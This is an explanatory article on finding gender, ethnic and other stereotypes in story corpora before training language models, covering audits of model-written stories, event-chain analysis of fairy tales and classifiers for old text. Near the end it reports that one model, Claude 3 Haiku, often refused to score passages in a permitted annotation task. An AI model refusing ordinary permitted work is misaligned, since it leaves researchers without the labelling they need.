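# Screening human-written stories for bias before generative models are trained on them

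## Why screen stories before training a model on them?

Generative language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic story writers, learn from very large collections of text, including novels, fairy tales, fan fiction and stories posted on online forums. Fiction exposes a model to dialogue, long plots and a wide vocabulary, but also to writers' assumptions about who is brave, who is beautiful, who steals and who needs rescuing. Screening a story corpus (a collection of stories used for training) means looking for such assumptions before training, labelling the stories that contain them, and deciding what to do with each one.

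Developers have good reasons to include fiction in training data, and some researchers have proposed using stories to teach machines human values. But fiction may also be an effective way to spread prejudice. *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories* (2025) cites evidence that implicit stereotypes are more likely to influence people's beliefs when narration conveys them. Parents now ask chatbots for bedtime stories, so prejudices a model has learned from old tales can reach children.

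### How a model learns from a story

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening of a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, a program feeds the model real text, compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token becomes slightly more probable next time. The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

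L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

or, in words, the average over all positions of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a story has the word "prince" at some point and the model gave "prince" a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

Training a model to minimize its loss pushes it to reproduce a skew in the stories, just like any other regularity. Suppose a corpus contains a thousand sentences that begin "and the dragon fell to the", followed by "prince" in 900 of them and "princess" in 100, and nothing earlier in the stories hints at which word comes next. The average loss at those positions is lowest, about 0.33, when the model gives "prince" a probability of 0.9 and "princess" 0.1. A model that gave the two words equal probability would have a loss of 0.69.

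The first and largest stage of this process is pretraining, on text of every sort. The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. For example, in *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web pages, with a single pass over stories from an online forum. The model could then continue a one-line prompt as a story. Today's chatbots go through several more stages, together called post-training, in which they learn to follow instructions and to give some kinds of answers rather than others.

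### Where the stories come from

BookCorpus is a collection of several thousand unpublished novels that researchers gathered in 2015 from Smashwords, a self-publishing site. OpenAI pretrained the first GPT on it, and Google used it with Wikipedia to pretrain BERT, another influential early language model. ROCStories, from 2016, contains five-sentence stories about everyday events that paid online workers wrote for the corpus. *CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026) lists ROCStories among the human-written corpora widely used in story-generation research. Public-domain books, many of them from the volunteer library Project Gutenberg, supply full-length novels and fairy tales. In the United States, a novel published in 1930 became free to copy only in January 2026, so a corpus of free books largely reflects the manners and prejudices of earlier periods.

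WritingPrompts comes from a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. DeLucia and colleagues trained on a version with about 166 million tokens, or some 230,000 pairs of prompt and story. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had examined the dataset for hate speech or gender bias, and that they had not done so either. They advised anyone who wanted to release such a model as a writing tool to consult the research on bias first, for a literary reason as well as a moral one: "Normative and stereotypical narratives would likely be uninteresting." They were reporting only what they knew in 2020, so someone else may have checked the dataset. Still, their statement shows that a popular story corpus could pass from one research group to the next without anyone in the chain knowing of a check.

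### One tale, told two ways

An invented fairy tale helps to define the terms. A miller has a son and a daughter. One night the grain disappears from the mill, and a pedlar from the hills disappears too. The daughter, who is very beautiful, runs after him, gets lost and weeps under an oak. The son follows the cart tracks, fights the pedlar, and brings home the grain and his sister. The king gives the son a horse and the daughter a husband. The narrator remarks, "Hill people are thieves from the cradle."

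The narrator's remark is a stereotype, a belief about people's traits or behaviour based on the group they belong to. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition from psychology, with an emphasis on overgeneralisation.

Representation bias depends on how often each group appears in a dataset. If hill people appear in twelve of ten thousand tales, and millers and kings appear in thousands, the dataset has a representation bias even if all twelve tales portray hill people kindly.

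Narrative bias lies in the plot: who acts, who is rescued, who is punished and how the story ends. In one tale, for example, the son tracks and fights while the daughter gets lost, and his reward is a horse while hers is a marriage. No sentence about her is insulting, and one such tale proves little, since an unbiased story can also include a sister who gets lost. The bias becomes visible when sister after sister waits for her brother across a thousand tales. Escouflaire makes the same point about stories written by models, where bias can show in characters' agency, the roles they are given and genre conventions, as well as in word choice.

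In another version of the tale, the miller is the one who shouts that hill people are thieves from the cradle. The villagers beat the pedlar, but then the grain turns up in the barn of the miller's own brother, and the miller has to beg the pedlar's pardon. The offensive words are the same, but this version depicts the prejudice that the earlier one endorsed. A novel about slavery or persecution can hardly avoid such sentences. Many real stories fall somewhere between these two versions. In a story of that kind, the miller shouts, nobody answers him, and the pedlar never comes back. Careful readers will disagree about whether such a story endorses the miller's opinion.

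The loss is computed the same way for each token, whether it belongs to the miller's outburst or the narrator's remark. The two tales still differ as training material, because a model predicts each token from everything before it. A model trained on many tales in which an accuser turns out to be wrong can learn that angry characters talk this way and that apologies follow. If narrators vouch for the accusation in tale after tale, the model can learn that it belongs in the narrator's own voice. Only experiments can show how well a real model keeps the two patterns apart.

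### Stereotypes in the stories that models write

The most direct evidence of a problem comes from audits, in which researchers ask finished models for thousands of stories and count what recurs. For *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used prompts like "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son", varying the child's gender, the parent's role, and the family's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral) wrote 5,531 stories. Two people extracted the protagonist's attributes from 1,000 of them, and GPT-4o did the rest. Attributes related to appearance were 55.26% more frequent for girls than for boys. The words most associated with girls included "hair", "gentle" and "loving", while those for boys included "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". Settings varied with ethnicity. 76% of the stories for Middle-Eastern families took place in a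 desert, and 74% of those for white families took place somewhere magical.

None of this language is offensive. The stories averaged 0.06 on Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector with a scale from 0 to 1, so a toxicity filter would let them through. But they still reflect how the prompt described the child. Rooein and colleagues deleted the words "girl", "boy" and "child" and trained a small classifier on the remaining text. It correctly guessed whether the prompt had mentioned a daughter, a son or just a child in 57.7% of cases, compared with 33.4% for always guessing the most common answer.

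*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in ordinary vocabulary in a larger audit of 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models. The stories covered 35 countries of family origin and 12 narrators, from grandmother to family doctor. The audit compared stories for daughters and sons only where the model, country and narrator were the same, and counted words from psychologists' dictionaries of agency (striving, achieving) and communion (warmth, ties to others). Stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words. They also had 18.9% more words for high assertiveness and 14.4% fewer for high sociability. Agency words made up 32.1 per thousand tokens in stories for daughters and 34.9 in stories for sons, a difference of about half a word per story. No parent could notice that in one story, but the pooled difference had the same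 direction for all 35 countries.

Word counts are a rough guide to plot. Muthukumarana and colleagues tested how closely the counts matched readers' judgements of the stories. Three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs of stories and agreed well with one another. Their judgements of warmth tracked the communion counts (a rank correlation of 0.67), but their judgements of agency barely tracked the agency counts (0.25, with a margin of error that includes zero). The 8.5% is therefore a solid finding about vocabulary, but much weaker evidence of what the heroes do.

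Stereotypes about class, religion and origin need a different design, because nobody can list them all in advance. In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, placed that character in one of 36 everyday situations, and had the model generate the rest. They collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages, then used other models to identify 19 attributes of each protagonist. They counted an association between two attributes a and b if it was statistically significant and its lift, P(b given a) divided by P(b), was at least 2, meaning that b was at least twice as common among protagonists with a as among all protagonists.

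The procedure yielded 1,580 distinct associations, many of them harmless, such as the one between old age and retirement. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated whether each reinforced a harmful stereotype. By their ratings, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for the best to 45 for the worst. Twelve of the 23 models gave Jewish characters jobs in finance disproportionately often, and all 23 steered non-binary characters into the arts. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Le Jeune and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds, since British raters may miss insults that readers in other countries would notice. They also point out that recent models score almost perfectly on multiple-choice tests of bias. Evidently, a model can recognise a stereotype in a test and still use it in a story.

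Human writers produce stereotypes too, so a fair audit compares models with people. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to complete a story in which a talking animal, such as a bear, cat or pig, says that it must go somewhere, and recorded the pronouns. Of 23,800 completions, 40.6% made the animal masculine and 2.2% feminine; the rest used "it" or repeated the animal's name. The Pudding, a data-journalism outlet, had earlier given almost the same task to 1,327 people, using only the version in which the animal goes to the river. On that version, the models made 2.8% of the animals feminine and 31.6% masculine, compared with 13.4% and 39.8% for the people. The models were more neutral overall, but mostly because they wrote fewer female characters, whose share was about four fifths lower than in the people's stories, while the male share was about one fifth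 lower. This is a plain example of representation bias. The human figures come from readers of one website who chose to take part, so they are weak evidence about the writers whose books trained the models.

*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) came closer to the training material by comparing stories that Reddit users and GPT-3.5 wrote from the same 97,219 prompts. The two sets differed on all six measures of emotion and description, but showed similar biases when sorted by the protagonist's gender. This similarity is consistent with GPT-3.5 having learned its biases from human text. However, GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models have been through much more post-training.

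### Why an audit does not reveal the source

An audit of a model's output may not show where a bias came from. Muthukumarana and colleagues state that their comparisons cannot separate the effects of training data, alignment (post-training that steers a model toward acceptable behaviour) and decoding (the rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities). They add that they have not shown the models to be more stereotyped than human authors. Le Jeune and colleagues found a quarter of their harmful associations in at least half of the models. They infer from this overlap that the associations have a common origin, probably in shared pretraining data and shared alignment methods. The inference is reasonable, but it does not separate the effects of the data from those of the alignment methods.

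Decoding can change a story's content even when the model and its training data stay the same. DeLucia and colleagues tried a decoding rule that favours text specific to the prompt by subtracting a multiple of the text's general probability from its score. As they raised the multiple, the stories contained more cursing, violence and dark sexual humour.

Even the direction of the skew depends on the prompt. When Masoudian and colleagues asked five models for a simple children's story without specifying anything about the characters, four heavily favoured men. In GPT-4o's stories, about 72% of the gendered names and words were male. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* reports the opposite for stories about people at work. The 2025 study tested ten models on 106 occupations. At least 80% of the stories had a female character in 35 of the occupations, and a male character in only five. The models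 wrote fewer men than American labour statistics or people's stereotypes would suggest. Old novels are unlikely to be the source of this surplus of women at work, and one plausible explanation is that developers deliberately corrected the models.

To find out where such a shift begins, researchers need a model whose developer has published every intermediate version. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used OLMo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They compared the base model produced by pretraining with the versions that followed each of three further stages, which were fine-tuning on instructions with sample answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations without being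 told the workers' gender. The odds that the worker was a woman rose at every stage, to 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the base model. The base model cannot follow instructions, so it received a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the first rise. The three later versions all received the same wording, so a change of prompt does not explain the other two rises.

Gadhia and colleagues then looked for the cause in the roughly 2.1 million examples of instruction data. Female nouns and pronouns outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and for most of the 15 occupations the examples mentioned men more often than women. An auditor who counted words in that dataset would have predicted the wrong result.

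Screening stories may still be worthwhile even though the later stages change the output so much, because those stages only partly hide the effects of pretraining data. In the same paper, the later stages raised the share of women across occupations, but the base model's stereotypes about which jobs suit whom persisted. Gadhia and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Thaler and colleagues, which traced links between gender and occupation from an older OLMo model's pretraining text into its output, where they were stronger than in the text. Experiments that alter the training data and compare the resulting models are needed to find out how much of the effect comes from stories, and how much would go if the stories changed.

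Some remedies take less work than screening. In a side experiment, Le Jeune and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt that forbade stereotypical depictions, and the number of harmful associations fell. An instruction to write diverse and inclusive characters did not have a comparable effect. But prompt instructions help only users who think to add the right one, whereas a change to the training data reaches everyone who uses the model.

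### What the law requires, and what a developer can do

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and those that form part of certain regulated products. A model that only writes stories would ordinarily not be high-risk. The high-risk rules apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

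For most story corpora, then, the developer chooses the treatment. The bluntest is removal, also called filtering, which takes the miller's tale, or just the narrator's remark about hill people, out of the training data. Down-weighting keeps the tale but reduces its influence, either by sampling it less often or by shrinking its share of the loss. To balance the corpus, a developer adds or repeats stories with the opposite pattern. These can include counterfactual stories, which are copies with one attribute of a character changed. In such a copy, the miller's daughter follows the cart tracks and her brother weeps under the oak. Marking leaves the text intact and attaches a warning or a control tag, a special token that labels the text as good or bad so that the developer can later ask the model for the good kind. Rewriting replaces only the biased passage. Finally, a developer can use the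 tale as a negative example, which shows the model what not to produce.

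## How can bias be found in a plot when no single sentence is offensive?

All of these treatments begin with a flagged story. A search for offensive sentences would flag the narrator's remark in the miller's tale, but it would miss the unequal parts that the son and the daughter play in the plot. Literary scholars find such patterns by coding books by hand, a few at a time. A program that does the same for hundreds of tales needs a unit to count, which is usually the event. An event consists of a verb, the character who performs the action (the agent) and the character it happens to (the patient).

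### From a tale to a chain of events

Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, built a series of programs that extracts events from fairy tales. They ran it on 278 tales from Project Gutenberg, averaging 2,533 tokens each. Most of the tales are European, including 84 Scandinavian and 45 Celtic tales, while one is from West Africa and one is from India.

The pipeline first finds the characters. BookNLP, a program for analysing fiction, groups the words that refer to the same person, so that "the son", "he" and "his" count as one character. The pipeline then infers the character's gender from pronouns and gendered words such as "daughter". It labels a character with neither, such as the miller, "unknown" and leaves that character out of the comparison of men and women.

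Another program finds each verb and labels its subject the agent and its direct object the patient. "The son fights the pedlar" yields a "fight" event with the son as agent and the pedlar as patient. A filter then drops verbs that seem unimportant to the plot and keeps those that are unusually frequent in this tale compared with the others. Next, a model called ECONET estimates which of two events happened first, and an algorithm sorts all the events into one sequence, using their order in the text where the estimates conflict. This produces an event chain for each character, which is roughly "follow, fight, bring" for the son and "run, get lost, weep" for the daughter.

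Many of the 1,431 different verbs in the corpus occur only a few times, too rarely to compare individually, so Toro Isaza and colleagues grouped the verbs into 172 types. They started from VerbNet, an existing classification, but it puts "harm" in the same class as "comfort" and "delight", so they split such classes by hand and added new ones for housework and battle. The grouping is still rough. Their list has "run" among the active verbs and "follow" among the submissive ones, so in the miller's tale the lost daughter would get an active event and her brother, who is tracking a thief, a submissive one.

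To measure the pipeline's errors, human annotators checked 188 sentences from 11 tales. The pipeline identified the character's gender correctly in 97.4% of cases and the role (agent, patient, both or neither) in 87.2%. It agreed with the annotators in only 73.4% of cases on whether an event mattered to the plot, a question on which people also differ. It ordered events almost exactly as they did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.974, where 1 means an identical order. But fairy tales mostly tell events in sequence, so a novel full of flashbacks would be a harder test.

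Some failures do not show up in these rates. BookNLP does not connect a description like "the girl" with a name like "Cinderella". In the miller's tale, it might take the "sister" whom the son brings home for a new person, so the daughter's chain would lack her own rescue. The pipeline also counts events that a character only imagines, and it misses a kidnapping if the narrator describes it as picking someone up and running away. Random errors mostly blur a difference between two groups, but errors that affect one gender more than the other can create a difference that the stories do not contain.

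### Comparing men and women by odds ratio

Suppose that a corpus has 6,000 events involving male characters and 3,000 involving female characters. "Rescue" accounts for 60 of the men's events and 5 of the women's. The odds of an event are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of times something else occurs, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

men: 60 / 5,940 ≈ 0.0101

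women: 5 / 2,995 ≈ 0.00167

odds ratio: 0.0101 / 0.00167 ≈ 6

Men perform twelve times as many rescues as women, but they also have twice as many events overall, and the odds ratio corrects for that. For the same reason, it cannot detect representation bias. A corpus with a hundred heroes for every heroine would have an odds ratio of 1 if heroes and heroines rescued people at the same rate, so an auditor also has to report the total number of events for each group.

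The ratio is uncertain because women carry out only five rescues. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 15, and two more rescues by women would lower the ratio to 4.3. To estimate their intervals, Toro Isaza and colleagues drew 278 tales at random from their corpus, allowing repeats, and recalculated every ratio. They did this 1,000 times and called an event type biased if its interval excluded 1. They also applied a standard correction to avoid dividing by zero when one group never takes part in an event.

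### What the fairy tales contained

The 278 tales had 33,577 events involving male or female characters, of which 69% belonged to men and 31% to women. Of the 257 combinations of event type and role tested, each of which occurred at least five times, 14% were biased towards men and 11% towards women, or about 64 in all. Chance alone would produce about 13 at the 95% level. The table gives some of the strongest results as ratios above 1.

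| Event type | Role | More common for | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming (comb, brush) | agent | women | 5.0 | 2.5–11.5 |
| Cleaning | agent | women | 3.9 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Cooking | agent | women | 2.9 | 2.1–3.9 |
| Marriage and love | patient | women | 3.4 | 2.1–5.6 |
| Defying authority | agent | women | 6.7 | 2.2–24.4 |
| Killing | agent | men | 6.6 | 4.0–25.0 |
| Battle | agent | men | 8.5 | 2.1–9.1 |
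| Failing | agent | men | 11.0 | 4.1–11.5 |

Most of these results fit the stereotypes that the authors had listed in advance from earlier psychological and educational research, but two contradicted them. Men helped others more often than women did, typically by supporting a parent or assisting with a quest. Women were more likely to defy authority, because many tales about a heroine begin when she disobeys her parents. The finding about defiance is based on only 21 events in the corpus and the one about battle on 14, so both could change considerably with a different selection of tales.

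The order of events revealed differences that single events did not. Men and women gained or lost possessions about equally often, but cleaning came just before these events far more often for women (an odds ratio of 12.4), while for men the neighbouring events included injuring and killing. The authors tested 327 pairs of neighbouring events and found about a fifth to be biased, although three quarters of the pairs occurred 11 times or fewer. They also cut each character's chain of events into thirds and found that the events typical of women were concentrated at the beginning.

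*A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied similar methods to 624 tales, with 4,405 male and 2,125 female characters. "Marry" occurred 223 times for the men and 195 times for the women, or about 1.8 times as often per female character. Zhou and colleagues write that before marriage, women weep and men kill. Their table of the most skewed events before marriage supports the claim about women, since it lists "cry" for them, but the men's verbs are "know", "say", "get", "come" and "read". The study is not an independent check on the smaller one, because their collections probably overlap. Both come from Project Gutenberg and include 28 Chinese and 24 Native American tales.

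### Verbs that imply power

Event types show what characters do, but a sentence also implies how much power and agency each character has. Researchers have compiled lexicons that score verbs for both. The best-known one dates from 2017 and has more than 2,000 verbs, according to *The blame game* (2023). It scores the subject of "attack" as an active decision-maker and the subject of "need" as passive. A character can have agency but less power, as in "She amuses him", an example from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) in which she has the agency but he has more power. The creators of the 2017 lexicon applied it to film scripts and found that women often had less power and agency, according to *Framing War Across Languages* (2026). That study uses the same kind of lexicon to examine how Wikipedia portrays wars.

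A program can add up the agency and power scores that a lexicon gives to each character's verbs, then compare groups of characters. This would pick up a tale in which the princess "waits", "begs" and "obeys", but it fails when the stereotype is an active one. Zhou and colleagues looked up the verbs most typical of women in the fairy tales they studied. The lexicon gave "bake", "spin", "comb" and "clean" positive agency and assigned the power to the person doing the work. It also treated "starve" as an exercise of power. Of the top 20 verbs for women, it rated 12 as positive in agency and only one, "blush", as negative, and it had no score for the other seven. A corpus could therefore show every heroine doing housework and still do well on this measure.

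One problem is that a verb has the same score in every sentence. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) describes an attempt to improve on this, in which annotators rated 300 verbs in each of English, Spanish and Russian. They saw the verbs in complete newspaper sentences, such as one in which a firefighter rescues a boy, whereas earlier annotators had seen only "X rescues Y". This makes the scores more realistic, but it does not solve the problem of "bake", because baking does take initiative and the stereotype lies in how often women are the ones who do it.

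### Motives and traits that the story leaves unsaid

Much of a character's portrayal is implied rather than stated. If a man guides a woman into a parking space without being asked, the reader may infer that she cannot park. Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, tried to automate this kind of inference with COMeT, a model trained to complete statements of everyday knowledge. They first replaced all names and pronouns with neutral labels so that the character's gender could not affect its inferences. Given a sentence in which the protagonist makes spaghetti for someone, COMeT inferred that the protagonist was friendly and wanted to feed the other person, who would be grateful.

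The study then compared the inferred traits with lists of words about intellect, appearance and power. It used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. A trait's score for intellect, for example, is its average similarity to the words on the intellect list. In human-written stories from ROCStories, male protagonists scored higher for intellect and female protagonists for appearance. Stories by GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same corpus, had the same pattern, with a wider gap in appearance. Some differences in motive appeared only in GPT-2's stories, where men's actions had more to do with risk and death.

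The authors also trained a classifier to guess the protagonist's gender in GPT-2's stories from COMeT's inferences alone, and it was right 68% of the time. They regard this as a sign of significant bias, but 64% of the GPT-2 stories with a protagonist of known gender were about men. If the test set had the same mix, always guessing "male" would have been nearly as accurate. The authors acknowledge that COMeT may also have added its own stereotypes.

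### Language models as readers

COMeT handles one simple sentence at a time, whereas a large language model can read a whole story and answer questions about it. *Show, Don't Tell* (Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 2,000 short stories that language models wrote for the study. The stories conveyed each character's intellect, appearance and power only through actions, without words like "clever" or "weak", and the models had to rate each quality as low, neutral or high. Google's Gemini was most accurate when it read the entire story and gave the ratings directly, but it also did better than COMeT when Gemini worked sentence by sentence.

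The reader's accuracy fell as the stories grew longer, even though most had no more than 30 sentences. Adding demographic details to the same stories revealed a more serious problem for an audit. Identifying a character as a woman lowered the accuracy of the power ratings by about 6%, while identifying a character as a man caused no such drop. An auditor who used this reader to compare heroes with heroines would measure the reader's bias along with the corpus's.

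Gemini has improved since then, but newer models do not necessarily read stories as people do. Muthukumarana and colleagues had a model they call GPT Astra-6 judge the same 50 pairs of bedtime stories as their human reviewers, using the same criteria. The reviewers had largely agreed with one another, but the model's agreement with their median score ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting dictionary words was no substitute either, since the counts for ability had almost no correlation with the reviewers' judgements (0.04). Fifty pairs are a small sample, but enough to show that a developer should test a model's judgements against people's before using it to screen a corpus.

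Such a test is easier when the questions are narrower. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of human-written science fiction and general fiction, used three language models to label what writers meant by "man" and "men", and people independently labelled a sample as a check. Software for this kind of work is also becoming available, including *LLM_annotate* (2026), a package for annotating fictional characters.

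Language models now do some of the reading, but researchers still use the older measures and end by comparing totals for two groups. *SPAGBias* (2026) calculated odds ratios for adjectives and the rate at which characters were agents in stories by GPT-4. In private settings such as the home, the rate was 0.81 for men and 0.51 for women. When a story had characters of both genders, the rates rose to 0.95 and 0.78.

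### A skew that no single story contains

Those totals are unavoidable, because narrative bias is often a property of the collection. Suppose a rule decides whether to keep each story by looking at that story alone. One collection has 500 tales in which a brother rescues his sister and 500 in which a sister rescues her brother. A second has 1,000 tales of the first kind. The rule must treat a tale with a rescued sister the same way in both collections, since the text is the same. Keeping such tales leaves the second collection skewed, while rejecting them empties the second collection and leaves the first with only tales of sisters rescuing brothers. A more perceptive reader who judged each story alone would not help, because they still wouldn't know what the other stories contain.

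In real corpora too, some biases are visible only across many stories. The fairy tales of Toro Isaza and colleagues contain 273 killing events, about one per tale, so a reader couldn't tell from any single tale that men do most of the killing. Masoudian and colleagues measured the gender gap in a story as the male share of its gendered names and words minus the female share. A story about only one boy scores 1 and a story about only one girl scores −1, but neither story is at fault. Only the average over thousands of stories showed how heavily GPT-4o favoured men.

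Descriptions can be skewed in the same way. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) examined seemingly neutral descriptions of characters in LitBank, a collection of literary texts. Taken together, the descriptions differed by the character's gender and, to some extent, the author's. Male authors gave male characters less feminine attributes than female authors did, while both described women similarly.

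*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) distinguishes an instance harm, such as a slur, which a single output can cause, from a distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that makes nearly every doctor male may not be. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives the example of Sparrow, a chatbot with a rule against stereotypes. Sparrow could follow the rule by never disparaging women scientists, yet still rarely mention women when users asked about notable scientists. According to the paper, earlier work on text generation found that reducing instance harms such as toxicity sometimes made distributional harms worse.

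*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) puts the difference in mathematical form. Let φ(x) be 1 if text x has some feature and 0 if it does not. A pointwise constraint requires φ(x) = 1 for every text, for instance that each biography be about a scientist. A distributional constraint applies to the average, as in

E[φ_female(x)] = 0.5

which requires half of the biographies to be about women. Each biography on its own has a value of 0 or 1, so none can satisfy or violate the second constraint. An auditor of stories could write the same equation for rescuers, although somebody would first have to decide that one half is the right target.

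### Can the stories be ranked anyway?

Even if no story contains the skew, some stories may contribute more to it than others. A developer could then rank them by contribution and treat only those at the top. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, showed that this can work, at least for newspaper articles and a simple kind of model. They trained word embeddings on 20 years of *The New York Times* and measured bias as the degree to which science words were closer than arts words to words like "he" and "man". If B is that measure, the contribution of an article is

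ΔB = B(whole corpus) − B(corpus without the article)

Because retraining the embeddings once for each article would take far too long, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one item were missing from its training data. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in bias matched almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985). Most articles contributed almost nothing to the bias. Removing the 10,000 that contributed most, less than 1% of the corpus, cut the bias in another type of embedding from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss on a standard test of word analogies.

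A ranking can find documents that affect the measured bias, but those documents need not be objectionable. The highest-ranked articles included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. Some of the effect came from a weakness in the measure. Rare words such as "hers" shift easily, so a few articles that contain them can change the score a great deal, and removing just 0.07% of the articles reversed it. An article's contribution also depends on the rest of the corpus. In a newspaper with many obituaries of women scientists, the same obituary of a man could reduce the bias. The ranking therefore does not justify judging stories one at a time, and a developer who changes the corpus has to recalculate it.

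Influence functions are less reliable for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions would pick out those sentences from the training data. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right pattern. The best result was only 35% for facts and 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself". A simple keyword search found the "himself" pattern every time. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, such as one about a boy who hurt his knee. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed texts or changed their weight.

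A skewed plot is likely to be harder to trace to particular training texts than grammar or facts are. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that a model plausibly learns from specific examples, yet interactions between examples still played a considerable part. They also cite research suggesting that influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing one text at a time, can miss the effects of a group. If a model learns a little about who rescues whom from each of a thousand stories, removing any one of them will change almost nothing.

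## How are passages labelled as biased, and how far can the labels be trusted?

Bias within a single passage, such as the narrator's remark about hill people, is easier to find than a skew in who rescues whom. A reader can point to the sentence and rate how bad it is, and a program can learn to imitate those ratings. Developers already run such programs over pretraining data, though few of the programs were designed for fiction. Most detect toxicity, a loose category that covers insults, threats and often any description of violence or sex. Others classify regard, which is whether a passage portrays a group positively, neutrally or negatively.

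### Why web classifiers misread old prose

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, tried an existing toxicity classifier on Common Corpus, a very large collection of free-to-use text from the French company Pleias. The collection's books and newspapers date mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, but the classifier was trained on modern web text. On its toxicity scale from 0 to 1, a Bible passage about tithes and forbidden food scored 0.99. So did a newspaper report about a man who cut his mother's throat, although the report describes the crime without endorsing it. A French text about church bells, much of it in capitals, scored 0.97.

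The classifier can mislabel old texts for several reasons. Scanning software misreads letters, which produces spellings that are rare in the classifier's training data. The classifier also tends to give higher scores to text with many capitals. Some words have changed meaning or are now used in different contexts. In one set of old newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal. The words "fear" and "army" also raised scores in harmless contexts. Arnett and colleagues suspect that archaic grammar alone raised the score of a Bible passage.

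In fiction, labelling also depends on who is speaking. A villain's threat can use the same words as a real threat, so a classifier that makes little use of context will flag both. It will also flag a battle scene, whether the author glorifies the battle or mourns the dead. Arnett and colleagues picked their examples from the texts with the highest scores, so the examples show what kinds of mistakes the classifier makes but not how often it makes them. Stereotype detectors can also be less accurate on text unlike their training material. The accuracy of one fell from 93.4% on benchmark sentences to 68.7% on real text.

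### From 15 passages to 2 million

Arnett and colleagues built Celadon, a classifier for old text. It grades each passage from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence.

| Score | What the passage does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions a stereotype or violent act "in an objective way", without promoting it |
| 1 | "Implies biased beliefs" or hints at violence, but not explicitly |
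| 2 | "Clearly expresses biased beliefs", but without much aggression or any effort to spread them |
| 3 | "Overtly promotes hatred" or one group's superiority, calls for violence, or describes stereotypes persuasively |

In principle, this scale can separate the two versions of the miller's tale. The version in which the miller has to beg the pedlar's pardon would score 0 for origin, because it mentions the prejudice without promoting it. The version in which the narrator endorses the prejudice would score 2 or 3.

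Annotators first scored 15 passages from American newspapers independently, then agreed on one set of scores. They disregarded slurs because they wanted the system to catch implied bias rather than particular words. The researchers then gave three language models a prompt containing the scale. Claude 3 Haiku often refused to answer or scored too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. The researchers judged Llama 3.1, a small model whose weights anyone can download, to be closest to the human scores. It then labelled 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, which make up the ToxicCommons dataset.

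The paper reports no overall rate of agreement between Llama and the annotators, and compares their scores on only two passages. Llama matched the people exactly on one of them. The other is a report of a brawl between Native Americans and townspeople in a grocery shop. The people had given it 0 for race, 2 for origin and 0 for violence, and Llama gave it 3, 3 and 2. (Race and origin were still separate dimensions at that point.)

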